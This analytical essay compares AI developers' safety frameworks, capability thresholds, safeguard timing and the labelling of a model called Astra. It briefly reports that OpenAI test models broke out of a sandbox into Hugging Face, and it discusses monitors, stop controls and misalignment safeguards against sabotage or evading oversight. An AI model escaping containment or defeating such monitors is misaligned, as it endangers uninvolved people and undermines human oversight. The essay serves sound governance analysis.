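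The thresholds match most closely in biology. OpenAI's High and Anthropic's CB-1 both concern help with known weapons for people with basic training, and both companies reserve their higher thresholds largely for new weapons. Anthropic's CB-2, however, is about helping a team, such as one with expert members and moderate resources. It also lacks OpenAI's alternative condition, under which a model is Critical if it can make a known but regulated pathogen entirely by itself.

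The differences are larger in AI research. Anthropic's benchmark for a dramatic acceleration is roughly two years of progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, in one year. OpenAI's late indicator requires progress five times as fast as in 2024. The comparison is approximate because the two companies measure progress differently, but a laboratory that tripled its pace could cross Anthropic's threshold while staying well below OpenAI's.

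Google DeepMind's biology and cybersecurity levels depend on expected harm, the likelihood of an outcome multiplied by its severity. To apply them, staff must estimate who would use the model, what those people would attempt and how often they would succeed. Staff cannot get these estimates from testing the model alone. The definitions are therefore closer to the risk thresholds that the Frontier Model Forum considered hard to use because data is lacking.

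### xAI counts answers

xAI's limits look more precise than anyone else's, but they measure something different. The company tests a system on restricted queries, which are questions it wants the system to refuse, and accepts the risk of deployment if the system answers fewer than 1 in 20. A model's score depends on its refusal training and on any filters around it. It does not show how dangerous the answers would be if the model gave them.

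A weak model and a much stronger one might each receive 1,000 restricted queries. The weak model answers 100, but its instructions are useless. The strong model answers only 40, but each answer would let a novice make real progress. The weak model fails a test based on the share of queries answered, at 10%, and the strong one passes, at 4%. Under OpenAI's rules, the weak model would get no label and the strong one could be labeled High, because OpenAI tests capability with a version of the model that almost never refuses.

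Even as a measure of safeguards, the limit is rather loose against a persistent attacker. If each differently worded request had an independent 5% chance of getting an answer, an attacker who made 20 requests would get at least one answer about 64% of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰). Real attempts are not independent, so the true figure could be higher or lower. The result also depends on which queries the company chooses. A system that answers 10 of 100 difficult queries fails, but if the company adds 150 queries that the system always refuses, the rate drops to 4% with no change in the system's behaviour.

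xAI has a second limit, for the risk that people lose control of a model. On MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure, a system must lie less than half the time. This also measures what a model tends to do, since a model that lies rarely may still be able to lie very well. Limits of this kind are useful for checking safeguards, and they leave less room for argument than "meaningful" or "many". They cannot replace a capability threshold, because someone who steals the weights can remove the refusals and keep the ability.

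### How the thresholds have changed

OpenAI removed its Low and Medium levels in April 2025 because, it said, they "were not operationally involved" in its preparedness work. It kept only the two thresholds that map to specific commitments. That is a sensible way to write rules for staff, but the lower levels had also let outsiders see when a model was getting closer to High. OpenAI has since brought back a lower level, Tier 1, in its legal framework. In cybersecurity, Tier 1 ranges from help no better than public resources to "material technical assistance to active cyber operations". That range is too wide to show much about a model's progress.

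OpenAI also removed several abilities from its threshold system. It split the old model autonomy category, keeping thresholds for self-improvement but moving long-range autonomy and self-replication to a list of research topics with no High or Critical level. It did this because it considered the threat models for those two not yet mature enough. It moved nuclear and radiological weapons to the same list, partly because so much of the relevant information is classified that OpenAI cannot fully study the danger.

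Removing persuasion was more controversial. The first version of the framework had a Critical level for content that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. OpenAI cited its criteria for tracked capabilities and argued that many of the problems need solutions from society as a whole. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi agreed that society has to respond to many aspects of persuasion but did not think this excused OpenAI. He also quoted an assessment by OpenAI's o3 model that recommended restoring persuasion at least as a research topic. A chatbot's assessment is weak support, but the objection is sound because a developer can measure an ability even when other people have to deal with its effects. In 2026 OpenAI listed harmful manipulation as a systemic risk in its legal framework, without defining tiers for it, and said monitoring after release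 may work better than testing beforehand.

Anthropic changed its scheme more thoroughly. Its earlier policy tied each capability threshold to an AI Safety Level, a set of safeguards named after laboratory biosafety levels. In version 3, it replaced this system with a list of dangerous abilities, and for each one it separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. The company said its tests had often failed to show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. It also argued that governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped and that one company could not meet the most demanding safeguards by itself.

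One of the three reasons, that the tests were unclear, is an argument against the old thresholds themselves, while the other two concern the obligations attached to them. Critics focused on those obligations, particularly the loss of Anthropic's earlier promise to pause. Chris Painter of METR also criticised the move away from clear thresholds, telling TIME that danger might now increase gradually without any single moment setting off an alarm.

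The change to the AI research threshold partly supports his worry. Anthropic's old policy had a threshold for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. Earlier that month, Anthropic had found it hard to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached this threshold. Version 3 has no separate threshold at that level and refers instead to the work of large, leading teams. Anthropic did add a category for models with enough access and independence to carry out serious sabotage, which covers part of the same danger. Still, Anthropic raised the threshold just as its models were approaching it, and it will find it hard to persuade outsiders that the timing was a coincidence.

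Google DeepMind has revised its levels twice since the summer of 2025. In September 2025, it said it had sharpened its Critical Capability Levels to identify the threats that need the strictest governance (Google DeepMind, 2025). The new cybersecurity level was arguably less precise, because it referred to additional expected harm, while the previous one required a model to reduce the cost of a high-impact attack by a factor of ten or more. On 17 April 2026, the company added Tracked Capability Levels in certain domains. If these are a lower step, as the name suggests, Google has introduced the kind of intermediate grade that OpenAI had removed a year earlier.

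### A single number for everyone

OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed a threshold that would avoid these disputes over wording. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) describes his post of 22 November, in which he asked developers to agree on shared limits based on perplexity and other measurements. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. For a text of N tokens (words or pieces of words), log-perplexity is

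−(1/N) × the sum of log p(token, given the text before it)

where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower number means better prediction. By Pachocki's figures, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on OpenAI's main dataset and GPT-4 about 0.91. If he used natural logarithms, as is usual, those scores correspond to a typical probability of about 37% and 40% for the correct token. At about 0.76, or 47%, OpenAI's models began solving open mathematics problems that the company had been giving them. He expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70.

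Developers would commit not to cross an agreed limit on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. With a numerical limit, nobody would have to decide what "many" means. But perplexity does not directly measure ability at particular tasks, so two models with the same score could differ greatly in their ability to attack a computer network or design a pathogen. Pachocki also acknowledges that a model can become more capable by reasoning step by step without lowering its perplexity. The figures depend on the text used, and outsiders cannot check OpenAI's because it measured them on its internal codebase.

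## Which safeguards can wait, and until when?

Some safeguards apply as soon as a developer finds that a model has crossed a capability threshold. Although the model already has the capability, other safeguards don't apply until the developer releases the model, uses it widely in-house, writes the standard that the safeguards must meet, or sees competitors accept the same limits.

### Until release

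When Heron, the invented model from earlier sections, reached High in biology, OpenAI's 2025 framework required security controls immediately but misuse safeguards only at release. OpenAI should start on the misuse safeguards well before release, because it commits to starting work once a model looks likely to cross a threshold, even without a formal finding. It expects most releases to need few new safeguards because staff can reuse earlier ones.

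This order makes sense because a thief can copy the weights as soon as they exist, and no later safeguard will bring a stolen copy back. A stranger can't ask Heron for help with a pathogen until OpenAI gives outsiders access. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) similarly allowed the company to train more capable models once its ASL-3 security standard was in place, even if its misuse protections were unfinished. Unlike OpenAI's biology rule, Anthropic's deployment standards covered employees as well as customers.

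Employees are a small and known group, but they could still do harm. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* describes how a malicious insider could remove a model's safety filters and direct it to carry out a large cyberattack. Outsiders might also gain access to an internal model through weaknesses in the company's security. The misuse classifiers OpenAI now installs for employees address part of this risk.

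OpenAI waits longer to require some safeguards for AI self-improvement. At High, it requires only security controls. It treats High as the point by which it should have made much of the investment in safety research, operations and security needed for Critical. But protecting the weights from theft does little to prevent the loss of human control of the AI system, which is one of the dangers OpenAI lists for Critical.

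### Until large-scale internal use

At its High level in cybersecurity, OpenAI also requires misalignment safeguards for "large-scale internal deployment". Tying this requirement to scale is reasonable. If a model does something harmful once in 100,000 tasks, a team that gives it 500 tasks will probably never see the failure, while a company that gives it a million should expect about ten.

In February 2026, a dispute arose over whether the requirement also depends on another condition. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, and treated it as High in cybersecurity as a precaution, its first launch at that level. The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' promises, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without the misalignment safeguards its own framework required. The group alleged that this also broke California's Senate Bill 53, which requires large developers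 to comply with their published frameworks.

OpenAI denied this. It said the wording of its framework was ambiguous and that it had meant to require the safeguards only for models with both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy. It had no definitive test for long-range autonomy, so it relied on proxy tests and expert judgement, including that of its Safety Advisory Group, and concluded that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy.

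Both sides could cite the same row of OpenAI's table of thresholds. In the risk column, OpenAI says that a model able to bypass sandboxing or monitoring could, "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", compromise the company's ability to manage all its other risks. The safeguards column requires protection against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment but doesn't mention autonomy.

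OpenAI's reading has some logic, because there is little point in guarding against a danger that requires two abilities when a model has only one. But the rest of the framework supports The Midas Project's reading. OpenAI lists long-range autonomy only as a research category, and says that "as this category matures" it will decide how autonomy should affect its governance, including the milestones for deployment safeguards. Since the framework left autonomy's role in timing safeguards undecided in April 2025, it is hard to see how autonomy could already have been a condition for the cyber safeguards.

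High cybersecurity capability and long-range autonomy also overlap. OpenAI defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out a long sequence of actions, sufficient for a threat such as a cyberattack, without human direction. A model that reaches High in cybersecurity by automating whole operations would seem to have most of the autonomy that OpenAI treats as a separate condition. The condition matters more for a model that qualifies by automatically finding and exploiting individual flaws, since it might not be able to run a full campaign.

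The complaint also has a weak point, because the cyber row's line on misalignment safeguards requires them for large-scale internal use and does not mention public release. A critic who objects to the release itself has to rely on OpenAI's general rule that a High model needs safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk before deployment, whether the harm comes from a malicious user or from the model.

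Even under the stricter reading, OpenAI might not have needed to build anything new. Its framework accepts a lack of autonomy as an argument for safety, so the company could have used the same proxy tests, but it would have had to present them to the Safety Advisory Group in a Safeguards Report. Under its own reading, OpenAI could skip the report. A written case would have been worth having because OpenAI could measure the model's autonomy only indirectly.

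OpenAI has since stopped relying on the distinction in practice, at least for its strongest models. When it labelled Astra Critical in September, OpenAI said its safeguards had to cover the danger of unauthorised actions by the model, both in development and after release. It set no separate test for long-range autonomy. By November, OpenAI was monitoring all internal deployments that use tools, whatever their size. The disputed wording is still in the framework, however, and could matter again for a model labelled High.

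### Until someone writes the standard

In 2025, OpenAI had not yet decided what safeguards would be adequate for a Critical model. It promised to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. It made this promise for biology, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement.

Under the December 2023 rule, which SD Times' *OpenAI creates a framework for understanding and dealing with the risks* summarises, OpenAI would have had to show that its safeguards had lowered a model's critical grade before resuming work on it. The 2025 clause lets OpenAI resume work once it has specified the safeguards.

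A specification doesn't protect anyone by itself. If Heron reached Critical in cybersecurity, staff could specify within a week that it must run on an isolated network, then spend three months building one. The halt clause alone might let development resume after that week. OpenAI's framework also requires Critical models to have safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk during development, which should keep the work paused until the network is ready. Together, the two rules are fairly strict, but a developer that relied only on the halt clause could resume much too early.

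The clause also leaves the extent of the halt unclear. "Further development" could mean all training of the model, or only work that makes it more capable, and it could include successors built on the same methods. A total halt would prevent staff from training the model to behave more safely, which is a reason to allow exceptions, but OpenAI did not list any.

OpenAI published its requirements for Astra in blog posts, although it had planned to update the framework first. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), posted on 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out the Critical level. The post promised isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, stronger encryption of the weights, and monitoring of every use of Astra as an agent. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new security requirements,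 but it is unclear whether this partial pause satisfied the halt clause.

The post of 1 September came closer to defining a Critical standard. OpenAI wrote that safeguards must "robustly prevent" malicious users from developing exploits for unknown flaws in hardened critical systems, or from carrying out full attacks on hardened targets. They must also quickly detect and contain harmful actions that the model takes on its own. Safeguards could be judged against these aims, but the post doesn't say how fully they must meet them. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests of attempts to bypass its cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but did not say what rate would have been too low for release.

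Both posts are about cybersecurity. If a model reached Critical in biology now, OpenAI's staff could not use them to determine which laboratory instructions the model must withhold or whether trusted scientists could have an exception. The halt clause would apply as originally written, and OpenAI would again have to work out the standard after the dangerous ability had appeared.

Anthropic's 2025 policy set out the ASL-3 safeguards in detail but not those for the next level, ASL-4. Anthropic expected to need ASL-4 safeguards for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons programme. It said that a model able to accelerate AI progress dramatically would need at least ASL-4 security, which would protect the weights from theft by states. Anthropic planned to describe the biological and chemical safeguards in "a future update", and promised to specify the safeguards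 for each threshold before it trained or deployed any model that reached it.

The next major version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, 3.0 (2026), dropped this plan and kept the ASL names only for safeguards on existing models. Anthropic had found lists of controls for future models "overly rigid" and now preferred to specify what a developer must be able to argue. For a model that helps create new and far more destructive biological weapons, the developer should make a strong argument that neither use of the product nor theft of the weights makes a catastrophe from such weapons significantly more likely. Anthropic expects this to require security roughly equal to the fourth of five levels defined by RAND, an American research organisation.

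Version 3.0 therefore includes much of what ASL-4 might have contained, but as a recommendation to the whole industry. Anthropic's own plan is more modest. It will apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of dangerous uses, identify the most worrying routes to such weapons, and share policy proposals with governments.

Anthropic's objection to lists of required controls has merit. A control specified in 2023 could be useless against attacks in 2026, and a developer could comply with every item while missing a new danger. But an outsider can check whether a company has installed a named control far more easily than whether its argument is strong. Anthropic acknowledges this difficulty, writing that parties may differ greatly on what good risk assessment is, and suggests that outside bodies should eventually decide which arguments are adequate.

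### Until competitors do the same

Version 3.0 also ended Anthropic's pledge to pause. Since 2023, the company had promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk at an acceptable level. Version 2.2 had set out what would happen if a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that were not ready.

Anthropic could first use temporary measures, such as blocking answers on a dangerous subject or moving the weights to an isolated network, as long as they gave the same level of assurance. If no such measure was possible, it would withdraw the model from customers and replace it with a weaker one. If the problem was security, it would delete the weights. It would also pause the training of any model at least as capable until the security standard was in place. Anthropic expected to need the harsher steps rarely, but committed to them regardless of what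 competitors did.

The old policy also called for more protection when the evidence was unclear. If Anthropic could not show that a model was sufficiently far below a threshold, it would act as though the model had crossed it.

The new promises to delay depend on competitors and apply only to models Anthropic calls "highly capable", which for now means those that reach its AI research threshold. Anthropic will delay such a model in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such an argument, it will wait until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

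Anthropic's commitment to delay leaves out an important case, in which Anthropic and a competitor with poor safeguards both develop highly capable models in the same month. Anthropic has not promised to delay then, because it has no lead and the competitor can't make a strong argument for safety. If a competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic promises a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily a delay. Uncertainty about competitors now also tends to weigh against delay, because Anthropic must be confident about them before a commitment to wait takes effect.

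Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem, in which each company has an incentive to continue even though all might be safer if they stopped together. The danger to the public depends on what every developer does. If one stopped to build safeguards while the others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that stopped could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

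The argument against pausing alone is strongest where a pause by one company would only shift customers and researchers to less careful rivals. It is weaker if Anthropic is at or near the front, because its pause might slow the most advanced work and would give governments an unusually clear warning. The argument is also hard to trust, since any developer can say its competitors are less responsible. A promise to pause is most valuable when the developer has a lot to lose by keeping it, and Anthropic dropped its promise before the situation it feared had occurred.

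Anthropic says the old policy was useful as a "forcing function", a commitment that makes staff finish difficult work on time. It hopes the new Frontier Safety Roadmap will have the same effect, but says the roadmap's public goals are "not hard commitments". A team that misses one will have to explain why, whereas missing the ASL-3 standard under the old rule could have stopped the company's next model.

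OpenAI's framework deals with the same competitive pressure differently. If another company releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It must first rigorously confirm the release, conclude that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and publicly acknowledge the change. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the competitor's. This seems the better design, because the strict rule applies by default and OpenAI has to justify each exception openly. However, OpenAI still judges for itself whether the conditions are met.

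Anthropic offers more disclosure in place of its old pledge. It will publish a Risk Report every three to six months on all its public models and on internal models that pose significant additional risk. If the case for continuing relies heavily on competitors' behaviour, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve it. Anthropic also promises to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internally deployed model poses significant additional risk. The public may therefore learn about such a model only after staff have begun using it, and publishing the analysis does not by itself stop that use.

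### Tests without safeguards

Developers also deliberately leave safeguards off when they test what a model can do. A model that refuses every question about making a pathogen will score zero on a biology test, however much it knows, and the developer would then give it a label that was far too low.

OpenAI and Anthropic therefore remove the model's refusals for these tests. If OpenAI plans to publish the weights, it also trains the test version further, since outsiders could then do the same. Anthropic's 2025 policy told testers to assume that attackers might bypass the safeguards or steal the model, so the testers had to use a version without safety training that could hide its abilities.

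During the test, the model has its full capabilities and its refusals are switched off. Misuse safeguards on the public product don't help, because the test version doesn't have them. The public's protection depends on the sandbox, the security of the company's network, limits on who can run the test, and any monitoring that is in place. These protections must work even if the model does nothing to limit its own actions.

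In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face. Transformer reports that the models were running without guardrails. OpenAI later tested the safeguards its public products had at the time and concluded that they would have prevented the break-in. This is the company's own assessment, made with hindsight. If it is right, the public had less protection from models OpenAI was still testing than from its public products.

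Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher quoted by Transformer, compared the incident to a new aeroplane crashing on people on the ground during a test flight. The comparison works because the people at risk had no part in the test. Developers still have reason to test models with refusals off, since they would learn less with them on. But they need stronger containment for a capability test than for many ordinary uses, including when an outside organisation runs the test. OpenAI said in August that it would give its testing partners recommended security controls.

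### What OpenAI moved into training

After July, OpenAI brought several protections forward so that they apply while it is still building a model. The table shows which work each one covers.

| Safeguard | Work covered | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol; all use of Astra with tools | Detects unauthorised access, data theft, destructive actions and attempts to defeat safeguards |
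| No live internet access | Frontier model training | Keeps a model away from outside systems while its alignment is uncertain |
| Central stop control | Research workloads | Stops further output quickly when staff order a halt |
| Written safety documentation | Frontier reinforcement learning runs, under guidelines that OpenAI is still developing | Makes staff justify the run before it continues |

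Before July, OpenAI mainly monitored internal deployments and frontier reinforcement learning runs, which it considered the riskiest work. It did not monitor every run in which a model could use tools. The new system checks a model's internal activity as the model generates each token and passes possible problems to automated investigators, which examine the whole sequence of actions. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

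Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used for the inference that OpenAI monitors. Inference is running a model to produce output, and it is separate from the calculations that update the model's weights. Suppose a training run uses 1,000 units of computing for inference and 500 for updating the weights. Monitoring all the inference would take another 200 units, or about 13% of the original total. The actual percentage varies considerably between kinds of work. The extra computing is substantial, but it is easier to accept than stopping all training, and a company that watches its training closely may be able to pause one suspicious run instead of all of them.

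To make such pauses faster, OpenAI built a system called Control Room, which can stop further model output in research workloads within 35 seconds of an order, according to IT之家. It is part of the infrastructure that runs the models, so research teams don't have to build their own.

OpenAI bans live internet access in training, citing the current state of alignment research, its monitoring, and the security of the internet, but it may later revise this judgement. Enforcing the isolation caused considerable expense and delay. In the first days after the break-in, OpenAI stopped models in its research clusters from running wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It soon restored a limited way to run code, then reviewed the remaining work case by case. It moved safety and alignment research to the new environments first, which reduced the risk that tighter security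 would delay that research.

The written documentation that OpenAI called for in September is the least settled of the changes. The company aspires to eventually turn these documents into safety cases, which are structured arguments from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, the guidelines ask developers, among other things, to check training data for tasks that reward cheating, track whether a model recognises that it is being tested, and keep records that nobody can alter later.

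Several senior managers should review each safety case, and each should be able to veto the training run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. This would be a stronger internal check than OpenAI's framework provides for releases, where the Safety Advisory Group can only make recommendations. All the reviewers would still work for the company, but the managers responsible for a run would answer for its safety in their performance reviews, which would give them a personal reason to fix problems before it began.

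With these changes, a developer no longer has to finish labelling a model before applying safeguards to it. The monitoring rule applies to any model at least as capable as Sol, and OpenAI extended it to all of Astra's tool use when it could not yet rule out the Critical level. But the company announced most of these measures in posts and guidelines, which it can revise without changing its Preparedness Framework. Its legal framework of May 2026 covers its externally deployed models, and it applies that framework to internal models only in some cases, when the risk comes from a model getting around oversight.

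## How does a developer decide which label a model gets?

OpenAI now monitors its strongest models before it has settled their labels, but the label still determines what the company must do before release. The process of choosing a label starts with test scores and ends with a decision by a few senior people. OpenAI has published a good deal about the steps in between, much of it about GPT-6 Astra, which it labelled Critical in September 2026.

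### From test scores to a finding

OpenAI runs automated tests before every deployment that its Preparedness Framework covers. These deployments include new frontier models and smaller updates whose abilities have risen unexpectedly. The score that suggests a model may have reached a capability threshold is often based on measurements of how well human experts do.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the pass marks for biology. Astra took four tests on practical laboratory problems. OpenAI considers such problems one of the main obstacles to a novice making a known biological weapon.

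| Subject of the test | Pass mark | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology experiments that went wrong | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| Errors in published laboratory protocols | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Know-how that scientists rarely write down | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

The last column corrects for the model's safety training by counting each refusal as correct, which gives an upper bound on its score. This correction changed Astra's result on the third test from a fail to a pass. The test has 60 questions and a pass mark of 48. Astra's raw score corresponds to 38 correct answers, and counting the questions it refused or deliberately answered only in part as correct raises this to 54.

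Astra therefore passed three of the four tests, but OpenAI is considering retiring two of those three because they may have become too easy to distinguish between strong models. OpenAI has no rule for how many passes earn a label. Its Safety Advisory Group makes an overall judgement based partly on how reliable each test is. As a precaution, the company treated Astra as High in biology, but said laboratory studies might still change that conclusion.

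The group can request a closer look, which OpenAI calls a deep dive. A deep dive tests more directly for the danger that the threshold describes, but it is slower and more expensive. Even when the scores suggest that a model is near Critical, OpenAI lets the group decide when to request one.

### Who can overrule whom

Members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group serve one-year terms, and the company's leaders can reappoint them. The leaders also choose the group's chair, who makes the final decision on what the group recommends. The chief executive can reject that recommendation or act without one. OpenAI says the group has no power to "filibuster", so its members cannot delay a release by continuing to ask for evidence.

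Only the board can overrule the chief executive. Its Safety and Security Committee can demand reports and review decisions. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, and can report a suspected breach of the framework, but they have no vote on the label.

Anthropic also leaves the decision to its management. Under version 2.2 of its policy, staff argued in a Capability Report that a model was far enough below a threshold. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, decided whether to accept the argument. They had to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before deploying the model, but they did not need either body's consent.

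The Trust has gained some influence since then. Under version 3.2, which took effect on 29 April 2026, it can request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. It must also receive regular briefings. The Trust can therefore get a second opinion on a finding even if management does not want one. In its summary of the change, Anthropic does not mention any power for the Trust or the reviewers to reverse the finding.

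### Proving a threshold or failing to rule it out

A developer can give a model a label because it has shown that the model reaches a threshold, or because it can no longer show that the model falls short. These two reasons require different evidence. OpenAI explains in its legal framework that some tests can help rule out a dangerous ability, but passing them does not prove that the model has it. For example, a model that cannot solve laboratory problems on paper is unlikely to guide a novice through a real experiment, but the novice might still fail the experiment with help from a model that can solve them.

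Suppose 10 of 100 models could help a novice make a weapon. All 10 pass a written test, and so do 27 of the other 90. The developer can rule out the 63 models that fail. A model that passes has a 10 in 37 chance (about 27%) of being dangerous. To find out whether it is, the developer would need a study with novices, which can take months.

A developer that waits for proof may release a dangerous model without the right safeguards in the meantime. If it instead treats every pass as a reason for a precautionary label, it protects the public from all 10 dangerous models but also restricts 27 harmless ones. Precautionary labeling makes sense when a mistake could kill thousands of people and the safeguards impose a comparatively small burden.

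In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 safeguards without having determined that the model had crossed the threshold for help with weapons. Anthropic had been able to rule that out for its earlier models but could not for Opus 4, and its policy at the time required caution in such cases.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had no equally explicit rule, but OpenAI soon followed the same practice. In June 2025, as its models approached the High threshold in biology, OpenAI described the safeguards and outside testing it was preparing. In July it labelled ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and carries out tasks for its user, High in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm.

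Cybersecurity was next, and by 10 December 2025 OpenAI was planning as though each new model could be High in that area, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose 'High' Risk* (2025). In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model it treated as High for cybersecurity, again as a precaution.

Developers moved to precautionary labels because improved models were passing tests that had once ruled out danger, and because companies were releasing new models faster than anyone could complete a laboratory study on each one. A precautionary label let a company release a model with strong safeguards and continue studying it.

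The disadvantage of a precautionary label is that nobody may ever establish whether the model reaches that level. Fourteen months after ChatGPT agent, OpenAI was still labelling Astra High in biology as a precaution. The wording also becomes less careful over time. OpenAI writes in one part of the system card that it "determined" that Astra reaches High in biology, but later explains that it is only treating the model that way. A customer subject to the safeguards would notice no difference, but someone estimating the danger of a biological attack would need to know whether OpenAI had established the capability or was only taking a precaution.

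Anthropic has also tried preparing safety documents for a model without giving it the label. It found that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the AI research threshold but was uneasy about that finding, so it published a report on the risk that the model might commit sabotage, much like the one it would have had to publish if the model were above the threshold. The report gives the public more information than the finding alone, but any other safeguards tied to the label remain optional.

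### "Cannot rule out" Critical

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI published its first finding on Astra, which was that it could not rule out Critical capability in cybersecurity. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and automated tests from the previous few days. OpenAI called the assessment preliminary and had not classified Astra as a Critical model, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

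OpenAI applied "cannot rule out" differently in February, when uncertainty about GPT-5.3-Codex was enough for it to treat the model as High. With Astra, it responded to uncertainty by tightening security and testing more, but did not, for the moment, apply the Critical label. A precautionary Critical label would have been consistent with its past practice, because OpenAI wrote in its May 2026 legal framework that it had treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule out that they had.

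OpenAI had a reasonable case for waiting. Astra was not yet on sale, the company was already restricting how staff could use it, and a few more weeks of testing might settle the question. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* suggested this could be the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing one of its models because of cyber concerns. OpenAI also voluntarily told the White House about the delay, which suggests it was not trying to hide the problem.

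### The evidence for the label

By 1 September, OpenAI believed that Astra met the Critical threshold. This was no longer a precautionary finding, and the company supported it with automated tests, work by its own experts and an outside evaluation.

On ExploitBench, a public test in which a model tries to build working attacks from 41 known flaws in a browser component, Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning setting OpenAI tried. OpenAI warned that the score might be inflated because the flaws were public and might have appeared in Astra's training data. In one task, the model failed with the flaw it had been given, then succeeded with a different published flaw that it recalled. The first condition for Critical also concerns previously unknown flaws, so even a perfect score on known ones could not determine the label.

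OpenAI therefore built a newer internal set of 20 serious vulnerabilities made public between June and August 2026, after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra took control of its targets much more often than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and generated far less text. While working on these known flaws, it also discovered and used two that nobody had reported. Those discoveries are better evidence than the perfect score, because Astra could not have memorised unreported flaws.

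Another internal test was based on software like that used in OpenAI's own systems, and nearly all of the software's flaws were unknown to the public. Astra succeeded against 10 of 22 targets, and Sol against one. OpenAI published a pass mark for every biology test but gave none in its written account of the cyber benchmarks, so readers can't tell what score would have counted as Critical.

The expert tests matched the threshold's wording most closely. OpenAI gave Astra a widely used browser and the core of an operating system, and told it to find and exploit unknown flaws in them. The experts could step in for safety and check the results, but they could not suggest ideas or steer the research.

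Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours. The experts then realised that the version they had supplied lacked some of the official release's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack to that release. It succeeded after another 12 hours. Astra also went from an ordinary user's permissions to full control of the operating system within 12 hours. OpenAI reported the flaws to the software's maintainers and did not publicly name the products.

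The experts were involved in that they asked Astra to try again and gave it a new target, but they didn't help it reach that target. So there is fairly little doubt that the model could do this kind of work by itself, at least against these two products.

Tests by Irregular, an outside security laboratory, were less one-sided. Astra solved 86 of its 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, while Sol solved 34. The successes involved previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases, among others. In a separate test of long attacks, Astra completed nine of ten scenarios at least once. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

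Irregular's "fully hardened" targets may have had more protection than the "hardened" ones OpenAI's experts used, so the results don't necessarily contradict each other. Still, OpenAI had a lot of discretion, since it could have cited Irregular's results to argue that Astra was still High and instead chose Critical. OpenAI also did not say which of the two conditions for Critical the model had met. Its summary closely follows the first, finding and exploiting unknown flaws, and the evidence for that is considerably stronger than for the second, new end-to-end attacks.

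### The 25 days before the label

Between 7 August and 1 September, OpenAI stopped some of its work on Astra and other advanced models and continued the rest.

| Work | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Astra work that did not meet the new security standard | Paused it from 7 August; a "significant number" of jobs were still waiting on 18 August |
| Astra training and tests that met the standard | Continued them under closer monitoring |
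| Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Paused it for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, then continued at a smaller scale |
| The largest planned frontier run of reinforcement learning | Held it back until 28 August |
| Some smaller experimental training runs | Still held them back on 1 September |

The finding on Astra led to stricter rules for a slowdown that had already begun. OpenAI linked the two-week pause to the break-in and gave no exact dates, so some or all of the pause may have happened before 7 August. Earlier that week, an OpenAI employee told a security conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", according to Axios.

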